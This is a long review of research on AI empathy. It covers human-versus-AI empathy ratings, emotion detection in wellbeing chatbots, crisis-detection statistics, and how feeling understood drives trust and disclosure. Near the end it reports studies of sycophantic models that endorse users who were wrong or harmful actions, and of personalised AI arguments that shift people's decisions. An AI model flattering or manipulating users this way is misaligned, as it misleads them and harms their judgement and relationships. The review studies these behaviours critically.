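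The difference in empathy ratings between AI and human replies is well established. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry (2026) in which all 19 effects favoured AI. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.54, meaning AI replies scored about half a standard deviation higher. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time.

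### Advice for people facing harassment

In *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), the researchers put readers in a position closer to that of a recipient by asking 431 people to imagine that a stranger had sent them an abusive comment on social media and that they had asked for support. Each person then read three replies, one each from GPT-4o, a mental health professional and a layperson. The introduction to the replies didn't identify their writers.

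On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of feeling heard averaged 5.43 for GPT-4o's replies, 4.15 for the professionals' and 4.39 for the laypeople's. The results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online abuse, and adjusting for reply length made no difference.

This doesn't show that people would feel more heard by GPT-4o than by a therapist. The professionals typed a reply to an imaginary patient who had received a single abusive comment, and they couldn't ask what had happened or how the patient had taken it. Bergner and colleagues found that human replies of both kinds contained 1.3 coping strategies on average, while AI replies contained 5.6. Many of the human writers probably saw no need to say more than "ignore it and block them". Participants also read all three replies, so a brief one may have looked worse beside a thorough one.

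The study also shows how much the choice of judge matters. Before recruiting the 431 readers, Bergner and colleagues had GPT-4o rate a larger set of replies for three qualities. The table gives the AI replies' lead over the professionals' replies according to each judge:

| Quality | Lead according to GPT-4o | Lead according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 3.22 | 0.72 |
| Emotional validation | 3.48 | 1.18 |
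| Encouragement to act | 4.08 | 1.61 |

People and GPT-4o both favored the AI replies, but GPT-4o's margins were two and a half to four and a half times as large. The sets of replies differed, since GPT-4o judged replies from four models, including its own, while people read only a sample of GPT-4o's. Still, a company that uses a language model to grade its app's empathy could easily overestimate how much empathy users will notice.

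Practical advice had opposite roles in the two experiments. Bing Chat offered less of it than people did, GPT-4o offered more, and both made readers feel more heard. Holding back on advice therefore can't be the general reason for AI's advantage. It probably depends on what the person came for, because someone who asks how to answer an insult wants suggestions, while someone describing a parent's illness may not. Readers did find more emotional support or validation in the AI replies in both cases, which makes it the better candidate. (Validation can also shade into flattering agreement, which feels good for worse reasons.)

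### Displayed "thinking"

Some chatbots now show users a short text about their aims before answering, usually described as "thinking". Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested whether such text changes how people see the chatbot. Participants told it about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings. One group then saw a five-second panel with a statement of emotional support, such as an aim to provide "a safe and supportive environment". A second saw a statement about expert guidance, and a third saw no panel.

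The chatbot followed the same instructions to produce its suggestions in all three groups, but participants who saw the emotional statements found it warm, empathic and caring, while those who saw the statements about expertise found it competent and trustworthy. Those who saw no panel found it less warm and thought it made little effort. All participants had brought their own problems, so they were judging the chatbot as recipients of its suggestions.

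The emotional panel described the chatbot's good intentions, but it could also repeat the user's feelings. In one example, a user had written about feeling overwhelmed, and the panel displayed a message that the chatbot wanted the user's "feelings of being overwhelmed" to be validated. This combines a paraphrase with validation, the two tactics that open most AI replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study. Users may have liked seeing their feelings repeated, whatever they thought of the chatbot's aims.

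Cox and colleagues cite a related experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues, in which a mental health chatbot displayed remarks such as "That makes me sad" near the text box. These remarks also raised perceived empathy, although they described the chatbot's feelings, not the user's. So a chatbot may seem more empathic just by claiming to have a feeling, even if it has no such feeling and has detected nothing more in the user's message.

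### Beliefs about the source

The effect of the AI label has appeared in much larger samples than Yin and colleagues used. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Hebrew University, reports nine studies with a total of 6,282 participants. The researchers used AI to write the replies but told some participants that a person had written them. People rated identical replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them, so the difference must come from what they believed about the source.

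Participants also rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic the more they believed that AI had helped to edit it. This is weaker evidence, because a reply that sounded cold or formulaic could have prompted the suspicion.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment that randomly varied whether medical advice was labeled as written by a human, an AI, or both. People rated the advice as more empathic when the label named a human than when it named an AI (d = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation). The combined label did no better than the AI label. The labels didn't change how easy the advice seemed to understand, so people weren't just giving AI-labeled advice lower ratings on everything. Advertising human oversight of an app's AI replies may therefore do less to make them seem warm than the developer expects.

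The penalty isn't the same for everyone. Yin and colleagues asked people to rate their attitude to Bing Chat on a scale that ran from −3 to 3. The rerun of their data gives this equation for how much less heard people felt with an AI label:

label penalty = 0.90 − 0.41 × attitude

Someone with a neutral attitude would lose 0.90 points, while someone with a score of 2 would lose 0.08. If attitudes to AI improve as people get used to it, the penalty may shrink. But the causation could also run the other way, because if participants rated Bing Chat after reading their reply, a good reply labeled as Bing Chat's may have improved their opinion of it.

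### Choosing a person and preferring the AI's reply

Researchers had usually assigned people a reply from either a human or an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose the source and received a reply that really came from it. The first three studies used imagined situations, such as arriving at a parent's house and finding that the parent had died. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later read up to two replies written for them.

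| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2, imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3, imagined | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4, own life | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column gives the difference in feeling heard on a seven-point scale, except in the first study, which combined feeling heard with other ratings. In every study, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

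The preference for humans was moderate. In the fourth study, 48% of people chose a human for most of their situations, 26% chose AI for most, and the rest split their choices evenly. AI's lead in the ratings was small whenever the human replies were good or the situations were real. When crisis responders were among the writers, the lead fell to about a quarter of its size in the second study.

Because participants chose the source, the ratings for AI and for people aren't directly comparable. A participant might choose AI for a problem at work and a person for a bereavement, which may be harder to answer well. The comparison in the fourth study also leaves out anyone who always chose the same source, including those who didn't want to use AI at all. The ratings therefore measure how AI does with people willing to try it, in situations where they want it.

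Wenger and colleagues also measured "feeling heard" more narrowly than Yin and colleagues did. They averaged ratings of feeling comforted, cared for and validated, but did not ask whether people felt understood. An AI reply could score well on this scale just by being kind, even if it missed the point of the message. Bergner and colleagues instead asked whether people felt heard, listened to and understood.

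### Whether feeling heard by a machine is enough

Researchers agree on most of the facts but disagree about how valuable all this is. Michael Inzlicht and Anat Perry take opposite sides, but both co-wrote the meta-analysis that found AI's lead of 0.54.

Inzlicht and his collaborators judge empathy by its effect on the person who receives it. They argue that if someone feels comforted and cared for, it matters much less whether the source has feelings of its own. Wenger and colleagues list some practical advantages of AI: it doesn't tire of other people's troubles or avoid them, it costs little, and it is available at three in the morning. For many people, the realistic alternative to an AI reply is no reply until the next day, rather than a reply from a wise friend.

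Perry, who led the nine studies with Rubin, thinks that this leaves out what makes empathy valuable. Someone who empathises shares some of the other person's experience and chooses to give them time and effort, which are limited. That choice shows the recipient that they matter to someone. A machine has no experience to share, and answering one user takes nothing away from another. Perry developed the idea in a 2026 paper on empathy as a "predictive signal". *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026) describes AI empathy as lacking information about where the recipient stands in someone else's social world.

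Some invented numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose that the writer whose mum has a scan tomorrow thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain friend would help if the news were bad. A friend who would help has an 80% chance of sending a kind message tonight, and one who wouldn't has a 20% chance. If the message arrives, the probability that the friend would help rises to 80%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

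A chatbot's reply may be better worded than a friend's, but the chatbot sends a kind message to everyone who writes to it. A writer who thought there was a 50% chance that someone would help them therefore has no reason to change that estimate after reading the reply.

This would explain why people discount the same words when they think a machine wrote them. It also fits a finding from studies by Rubin and colleagues, reported by ScienceBlog, that participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply immediately. Their willingness to wait that long suggests they wanted more than comfort.

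Inzlicht's side can reply that kind words from a person are also a poor sign of how much that person cares. *What AI May Teach Us About Expressing Empathy*, by pilyoung, discusses research in which the empathy people felt was uncorrelated with the empathy they expressed. If so, people who feel heard by another person may also be responding to skilful wording. Wenger and colleagues also found that participants in all four studies thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than into the human ones. If perceived effort makes people feel that they matter, AI replies seem to have that effect.

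Perry's side has good answers to both points. In the example, the fact that the friend wrote at all that evening can be informative even if the wording isn't. On effort, Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have rated the AI's replies by how much work they would have taken a person. Perceived effort was also more strongly associated with feeling heard when the reply came from a human. In the second study, each extra point of effort was associated with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI ones. The gap was similar in the study of people's own situations, but with fewer ratings it was not statistically significant.

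The experiments support Inzlicht's view in the case they test, a single written reply from a stranger. People do feel heard by AI in that case, often more than by the human stranger, and it would be odd to call their comfort worthless because it came from AI. But Perry's argument is mostly about people who know each other, and strangers recruited for a study can't provide much of what Perry values either. For example, a stranger paid to write one message won't be there after the scan. Wenger and colleagues themselves ask how AI would compare with someone the recipient has a relationship with. Someone waiting for a scan might well find a friend's clumsy text less validating than a chatbot's reply and still reread the friend's text instead.

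## Do replies chosen by detected emotion help people more?

There is no good evidence yet that choosing a reply by detected emotion helps people more than giving everyone the same well-written reply. Few experiments have tested this directly. The closest ones were small and compared a warm, adapted chatbot with a deliberately flat one, so any benefit could have come from the warmth rather than from matching the emotion.

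### When a reading is worth using

Choosing a reply by detected emotion is justified only if the detection is right often enough and different emotions call for different replies. The personalised reply also has to work better than simpler alternatives, such as asking users how they feel or giving everyone the same good reply.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions depend on one another. Suppose that a reply suited to the writer's emotion improves their mood by 1 point, a reply meant for a different emotion improves it by 0.2, and a good general reply improves it by 0.7. Call these gains *m* (match), *w* (wrong emotion) and *g* (general), and let *p* be the share of readings that are right. Choosing the reply by emotion beats the general reply only if:

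p × m + (1 − p) × w > g, or p > (g − w) / (m − w)

Here the reading has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. If a mismatched reply lowers mood by 0.5 instead, the threshold rises to 80%. If frightened and sad people benefit equally from the same reply, *m* and *w* are equal, and even a perfect reading doesn't help in choosing between replies.

Current models' labels for specific emotions agree only modestly with writers' own, even when the text is a clear emotional story, so an 80% threshold would rule out many uses. General replies are also hard to improve on, because the template behind most AI replies suits many people whatever they feel.

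An error in detecting the emotion also affects every later step. Suppose an app labels the message about the scan as sadness and suggests looking at old family photos. The suggestion may suit sadness and be well worded, but a frightened writer might have preferred help with questions for the doctor. If the app identifies the emotion correctly 70% of the time, picks a suitable reply for that emotion 80% of the time and words it well 90% of the time, all three steps go right in only about half of cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504). This estimate assumes that the errors are independent, and it is a little low because a reply chosen for the wrong emotion sometimes suits the right one.

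### EMMA and the trials that followed

In *EMMA*, Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues (2018) tested a wellbeing chatbot that inferred mood mainly from a phone's location and the time of day, without using text. It sorted moods into four groups by whether they were pleasant or unpleasant and high or low in energy, and suggested a short activity for each group. The 39 participants were mostly employees and interns at one company. In the first week, the chatbot used the moods they reported, and in the second it used its own predictions.

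The predicted group was correct 56.6% of the time, compared with 41.5% for always choosing the most common group. Users liked the chatbot about as much in the second week as in the first, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took this as a sign that automatic detection could spare users the effort of reporting their moods.

It could equally mean that users didn't much care whether the activity matched their mood. Everyone went through the two weeks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the chatbot might also have hidden a drop in likability. People can also like a chatbot that doesn't improve their mood.

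Some users wanted the chatbot to leave them alone when they were happy, and one complained that its exercises "typically end up making my mood less positive". But the model's readings were least impressive on the distinction users most wanted it to make, between pleasant and unpleasant moods. It scored 82.2%, while always predicting the more common type would have scored 82.3%. Its valence predictions did contain some information, since they correlated at 0.43 with the moods users reported.

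*EMMA* also randomly assigned people to receive emotional or neutral wording. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how quickly or how often they responded to the suggested activities. Both groups received activities matched to their mood, so the study can't show whether the matching helped.

In *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues, 2019), the chatbot asked 39 people, probably the same ones, about their mood five times a day for a week. A random half got replies that fitted their answers, such as "I'm so proud of you" for an energetic, pleasant mood or "Hang in there" for a low one. The other half got a neutral thank-you. Positive moods made up 80.6% of reports in the first group and 69.1% in the second, a significant difference. A questionnaire about positive feelings over the whole week showed no significant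 effect.

This is the most encouraging result for matched replies, but the system asked users for their emotion instead of detecting it. The matched replies were also warmer and full of emojis, and either of those features could explain the difference. Users may even have reported good moods more often because the chatbot expressed pride when they did.

Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested emotion detection from text in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*. They gave 30 friends and relatives an imaginary computer problem and mood, then randomly assigned each person to one of two chatbots running on GPT-3.5. For one chatbot, a rule-based program called VADER scored the sentiment of every message, and the score determined which of three instructions about tone the chatbot received. The other chatbot always had instructions to stay stoic and focus on the problem.

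| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Adapted to sentiment | Always stoic |
|---|---|---|
| I trust this chatbot to help me | 4.14 | 3.13 |
| It has the knowledge to answer | 4.36 | 3.44 |
| It was supportive and understanding | 4.21 | 3.31 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the third just missed (p = 0.053). Users trusted the adapted chatbot more, but it solved no more problems. Average negative emotion across the two groups fell from 2.49 to 1.90, with no significant difference between the groups.

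The study could easily have missed a real difference in mood, because with 14 people in one group and 16 in the other, it could reliably detect only a very large effect of about one standard deviation. It also assigned participants their moods, and imagining a crash in Word is a poor substitute for real worry about a parent's medical scan.

A better trial would give one group replies chosen by detected emotion, a second group replies chosen by the emotion users had reported, and a third group equally warm replies that ignored the emotion. The difference in outcomes between the second and third groups would measure how much perfect emotion detection helps, and the difference between the second and first would measure how much of that benefit is lost to detection errors. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need roughly 400 people in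 each group.

### Trials of whole products

Larger trials of wellbeing chatbots usually compare whole products. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Two chatbots can differ in their exercises, instructions and much else, so this kind of comparison can't isolate the effect of adapting replies to emotion. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an app called Flourish, reports higher resilience but no significant effect on negative feelings. According to the paper, general engagement with the app, such as a sense of being supported, could explain some of the benefits.

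The best evidence for tailoring comes from comparing trials. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which personalised and empathic chatbots tended to have larger effects on depression and anxiety. But nobody randomised those features across the trials, and developers who personalise a chatbot may also have made it better in other ways. The same analysis found no significant long-term effects.

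Direct comparisons have been less favourable. *Moodie* (2026) compared plain GPT-4o with a chatbot that chose coping strategies to suit each user's situation, for people troubled by a fear of missing out. After a week, users of both chatbots blamed themselves less and dwelt less on their worries, with no detectable difference between the two groups. In a pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people found an exercise coach more enjoyable and satisfying when it didn't express empathy. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every message and wrote longer replies, which may be why people liked it less.

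### PAIR's four strategies

PAIR, the companion that 19 people used for two weeks, chose its support mainly by estimating how intense the user's emotion was and how much control they had over the situation. The table shows the strategy PAIR favoured for each combination, an example, and the average rise in valence, on a nine-point scale, in sessions that used it.

| Intensity | Control | Strategy | Example | Rise in valence |
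|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Change the situation | Start with the easiest part of a task | 0.67 |
| Low | Low | Think about it differently | Weigh self-blame against work already done | 0.59 |
| High | Low | Calm the reaction | Breathe slowly before an exam | 0.45 |
| High | High | Shift attention | Take a snack break | 0.37 |

If PAIR misjudged the intensity of an emotion, it could therefore offer the wrong kind of help. The writer waiting for the scan has little control over it. If PAIR read "I'm fine" literally, the grid would favour suggesting a new way of thinking about the scan, when a badly frightened person might first need to calm down. (PAIR's rules also considered timing and could override the grid for a future event.) Since PAIR's users complained of misjudged intensity, such errors were probably not rare.

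PAIR also estimated how users felt after the conversation, and its estimates of their arousal were on average 1.1 points lower than their own ratings. An app that used such estimates to measure its success would overestimate how much it had calmed people, and might keep using a strategy that wasn't working.

Quan and colleagues compared the four strategies within each participant and found no detectable difference in how much valence rose (p = 0.897). Users also rated the strategies about equally helpful. These results don't show that the choice of strategy is unimportant, because PAIR gave different strategies to people in different situations.

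Equal average gains from two strategies don't show whether matching strategies to problems helps. Suppose there are two kinds of problem and a strategy suited to each. Each strategy raises mood by 0.8 points for the problem it suits and by 0.2 for the other. A system that always matched them correctly would record an average gain of 0.8 for both strategies, even though each wrong match would have reduced the gain by 0.6. The averages would also be equal if both strategies raised mood by 0.5 for every problem, but then matching would make no difference.

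Sessions also started at different valence ratings. Those that began at 4 or less gained 1.34 points on average, while those that began at 7 or more lost 0.11. Very low ratings tend to rise and very high ones tend to fall regardless of what happens between ratings, so a strategy that PAIR used only when users felt bad could look effective even if it had no effect.

The same problem affects a more suggestive finding. Arousal fell by 0.55 points in sessions that began anxiously and rose by 0.78 in those that began with dejection, while valence rose in both. Replies that calmed anxious people and energised dejected ones could produce this pattern, but so could ratings drifting back towards the middle. To find out whether matching helps, researchers would need to replace PAIR's chosen strategy with a random one in some sessions. They could then compare the sessions where the two strategies happened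 to match with those where they differed.

Users' reasons for ignoring advice suggest that emotion is often the wrong basis for choosing it. One user couldn't get a suggested drink at five in the morning, and another didn't have time for a walk. *EMMA* once suggested visiting a colleague's office to someone who was working from home. Two people with the same fear could also want different things from the conversation. Some PAIR users wanted reassurance, others wanted a push to act, and one said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you".

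### Personalisation that users notice

Two experiments from September 2026 tested personalisation based on facts about the user instead of detected emotions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations, another's used a survey the person had filled in, and a third's had no information about them.

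People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it made no detectable difference to how close they felt to the chatbot or how appropriate they found its replies. Perceived usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, and personalisation didn't speed up the rise. PAIR's helpfulness ratings also rose, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Without a comparison group, a developer could credit such a rise to the data the app had gathered about its users, when people may just be getting used to the app.

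After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take their chatbot's advice than people with non-personalised ones, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a chatbot may feel presumptuous if it seems to know you too soon. But the chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the instructions to personalise may alone have caused the effect. The gap narrowed later, especially in the survey group.

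This experiment was a favourable test of personalisation in one respect, because users supplied the information themselves and it was presumably mostly right. A system that has to guess is at a disadvantage. However, the researchers didn't test attributes that the model had inferred, and a person's hobbies and history are different from what they feel at the moment.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a large effect, but on decisions. They asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. For half the participants, it used the same evidence and made the same recommendation as for the others, but tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income or household.

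Of the people who got these personalised arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. Their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were also roughly double. They reported feeling more influenced, but seven ratings of the AI, including its quality, likeability and trustworthiness, showed no detectable change. Adapting the AI's style to each person's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

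Moving towards the AI's ranking didn't improve people's choices, because the companies were comparably good investments and the researchers had assigned the ranking by rotation. The experiment therefore shows that personalised content can persuade people, but not that it helps them. A reply tailored to a user's fear might also change whether they ring the hospital or cancel an appointment, for better or worse, without changing the app's ratings. Developers would have to measure what users do afterwards to detect such effects.

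### Detecting acute distress

Changing the reply is most clearly justified when a user is in acute distress, because someone in danger needs something other than a journaling prompt. But acute distress is rare in most apps, so it is hard to detect without many false alarms.

Suppose an app receives 10,000 messages, 500 of them from people in acute distress. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the messages from people in distress, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

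| | Acute distress | No acute distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| No alarm | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,425 messages, so its accuracy is 94%. But only 400 of its 875 alarms are right, or 46%.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common distress is:

share right = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

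If only 50 of the 10,000 messages came from people in acute distress, about 7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If a developer tested it on a set where half the messages came from people in distress, 94% of its alarms would be correct, and the developer might expect the same with real users.

Misses and false alarms need different fixes. The 100 people whom the detector misses never see the crisis message, so improving it won't help them. They get the ordinary reply, so that reply has to be safe for someone in distress. It could invite them to say more, for example, and the app could always show a way to reach a person.

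The 475 people who set off a false alarm see the app's response to it. If the app stops the conversation and displays a helpline number, someone who was only venting about work may feel dismissed and write less openly next time. A better first response would usually be to ask directly and kindly whether the person is safe, and to offer urgent help in the same message. This is a small burden on the 475 people and doesn't delay help for the 400.

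How sensitive the detector should be also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% and reduced specificity to 90%. The app would find 50 more people in distress and raise 475 more false alarms, or 9.5 for each extra person found. That seems worthwhile if an alarm leads to a question, but much less so if it leads to a call to the user's family.

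Average ratings would barely change because of these errors. If users normally rate replies 5.5 out of 7, but the 100 people the detector missed give 2 and the 475 false alarms get 4, the average falls only to 5.39. A slow server could cause the same drop. The real drop might be even smaller, because people in acute distress may leave without rating the reply, and some may give a high rating to a kind reply that didn't address the danger.

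People reading a supportive reply can also fail to notice what is wrong with it. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared AI replies written in the style of a friend or a therapist. The friend-style replies more often endorsed the user's view of events, including moral judgements, which could make a conflict worse. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the replies that experts had identified as endorsing the user's view, and helpfulness ratings for the two styles were broadly similar. Developers therefore need trained people to check a sample of messages, including many that the detector didn't flag, and to examine misses and false alarms separately.

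### Stating, guessing or asking

An app that isn't sure what a user feels can state its reading anyway, offer it as a guess or ask. For the message about the scan, the three designs might look like this:

| Design | Example | If the reading is wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | "You're feeling sad about your mum." | The user has to contradict the app | Errors and suggestion |
| Guess | "It sounds as if you might be sad. Is that right?" | The user can say no | Some suggestion, some effort |
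| Ask | "How are you feeling about tomorrow?" | No reading to be wrong | Effort for every user |

Stating the detected emotion is the quickest and riskiest option. If readings are right for 60 users in 100, the other 40 see a wrong emotion presented as a fact, and the experiment with "stressed" and "alert" labels suggests that some of them will adopt it. Stating the emotion makes most sense when the user has already named it, since the app is then only repeating it.

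A guess gives people a chance to correct it. If half of the 40 users with wrong guesses do, the app ends up with the right emotion for 80 users. But people may not bother, or may defer to the guess. A correction is also useful only if the app retains it, which PAIR didn't always do.

Asking users what they feel avoids suggesting an answer, and a chatbot can run a whole session this way. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, built a chatbot that put 11 set questions to 100 employees of a technology company. The fifth asked what they felt when they had their most troubling thought. The chatbot asked for more detail when an answer was vague, but left users to find their own new perspective. Their stress about the situation fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, but there was no control group, so writing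 about the problem for a few minutes might have done as much. Users valued the structure, although some found the conversation scripted.

Asking people how they feel also influences them. One participant in the 2019 mood study wrote that answering a survey "forces me to define an emotional profile", which then affected their later ratings. Frequent questions also annoy people, which is why *EMMA* was automated. Some people can't name what they feel. An app could ask them first and suggest a couple of possibilities only if they get stuck, so that its guess doesn't replace an answer they already had.

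The earlier equation helps to decide when a question is worth the trouble. If users answer correctly, asking beats acting on the reading whenever the cost of the question is less than:

(1 − p) × (m − w)

If readings are right 70% of the time, with the first set of gains above, that comes to 0.24 points of mood, so a brief question would probably be worthwhile. If the app would give the same reply whatever the answer, asking can't improve the choice of reply, though it may still show interest. It is also better to ask about whatever would change the reply most. For the writer waiting for the scan, that may be whether they want to talk about tomorrow or think about something else tonight.

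## When does feeling understood lead people to trust an AI too much?

Feeling understood leads people to trust an AI too much when they take that feeling as evidence of abilities that have little to do with reading emotion. Someone whose chatbot seems to understand their feelings may conclude that it also gives sound advice, would notice if they were in danger, and keeps their conversations private. They trust it too much if they then rely on it for these things more than its reliability justifies.

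Suppose the writer whose mum has a scan tomorrow gets a kind, perceptive reply and then asks whether a new symptom can wait until the appointment. The first reply required only recognising worry in a short message, but answering this question requires medical knowledge and facts about the mother that the writer may not have mentioned. Whether the conversation stays private depends on the company's servers, staff and policies, which the writer can't judge from the wording of a reply.

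Between people, feeling understood is often a reasonable basis for trust. A friend who can tell that "I'm fine" isn't true has probably known the writer for years, so the friend may also know what advice would suit them and have reasons to keep their secrets. A chatbot can recognize feelings without having those other qualities, or have one of them without recognizing feelings. Most AI replies use wording that makes people feel heard, so users can't tell from it which models handle medical questions well or which companies are careful.

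### What people's trust rests on

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, the participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations. Most also uploaded chats, and all gave an interview. They said the AI's ability to accurately understand what they had shared was crucial to their trust.

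Another reason 11 people gave for trusting the AI was that they had checked what it told them, for example against what a doctor had said. Those checks are real evidence about its advice. But 17 came to trust it by learning to shape its replies, and one liked it because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Such replies may suit the user better, but when they agree with the user, that is no longer an independent opinion.

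Most participants showed some caution. Twenty-one stressed that they controlled the conversation and judged the answers for themselves, 13 worried about misleading replies, and 12 worried about flattery or dependence. Yet 11 also described habitual use and growing closeness. One said that after six months the conversations started almost automatically, as "an emotional dump". People who are sceptical in an interview may be less so when they use the app late at night.

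The study shows the reasons frequent users give for their trust, but not how common those reasons are or whether they actually cause the trust. It excluded anyone taking mental health medication, and it probably missed people who had stopped using chatbots after a very bad experience.

A much larger survey measured how trust relates to users' other beliefs. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from the 1,343 people in a seven-country sample who used AI for emotional support. It used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which each quality is measured by several survey questions. The table gives the standardised coefficients.

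| What users perceived | Link with trust | Link with perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Personalisation | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Bias | −0.11 | −0.30 |

The 0.49 means that if two users gave the same answers on the other three qualities, but one scored a standard deviation higher on perceived privacy, the model would predict that user's trust to be about half a standard deviation higher.

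"Humanlikeness" combines questions about whether the AI understands feelings, whether it shares them and whether it seems human. The researchers had planned to treat these separately but merged them because people answered them so similarly, so the survey can't isolate feeling understood. The low coefficient of 0.15 doesn't show that humanlikeness matters little, because it leaves out whatever humanlikeness shares with the other qualities. Before that adjustment, humanlikeness had an estimated correlation of 0.75 with trust and 0.73 with perceived privacy.

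People who found the AI humanlike also tended to believe that it kept their data safe. They may have inferred privacy from warmth, or the pattern could come from a generally favourable view of AI or a habit of ticking "agree", since every pair of qualities in the survey had an estimated correlation of at least 0.61 in absolute value.

All these links are only correlations, because each person answered the survey once. Amat-Lefort and colleagues write that privacy "drives" trust, but people who already trust a chatbot may assume it is private. The privacy questions also measured what users believed, which may differ from what the companies did with their data.

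### Sharing secrets

Users may tell a chatbot more when it seems to understand them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who had perceived empathy from a chatbot (*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?*, 2026). At least 16 of them said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy.

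A few participants made the mistaken inference explicitly. One, who used the wellbeing app Flourish, reasoned that a company that presented its chatbot as empathic would make security a high priority. This participant expected less privacy from ChatGPT and was less willing to share deeply personal details with it. Users can't tell from a company's tone or marketing how long it stores conversations or who can read them. The inference still has some logic, because a company that sells emotional support has a reputation to protect.

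Most participants thought AI could not share their feelings or care about them, but they confided in it anyway. One participant felt able to share more because a computer program wouldn't make them feel embarrassed. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to limit what they disclose, and could lead some to disclose more.

The interviews can't establish that empathy caused people to share more. The researchers recruited only people who had perceived empathy, then asked them directly about its effect on what they shared. People also bring their most personal problems to a chatbot when they want empathy, so the topic could explain both the empathy they perceived and how much they shared. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

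People trust a chatbot too much when they tell it a secret because its manner led them to believe the conversation was private. But someone who knows how the company handles conversations may reasonably decide that the relief of telling it is worth the risk.

### Advice that flatters

Experiments show trust in advice rising as its quality falls. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum's users had voted that the writer was wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality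 and other harmful behaviour.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical version of a chatbot over eight rounds of chat. The table shows the effect of flattery compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

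| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair things | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| The AI is capable | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| The AI has integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| I would use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People trusted the flattering AI more, and it left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or make changes. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

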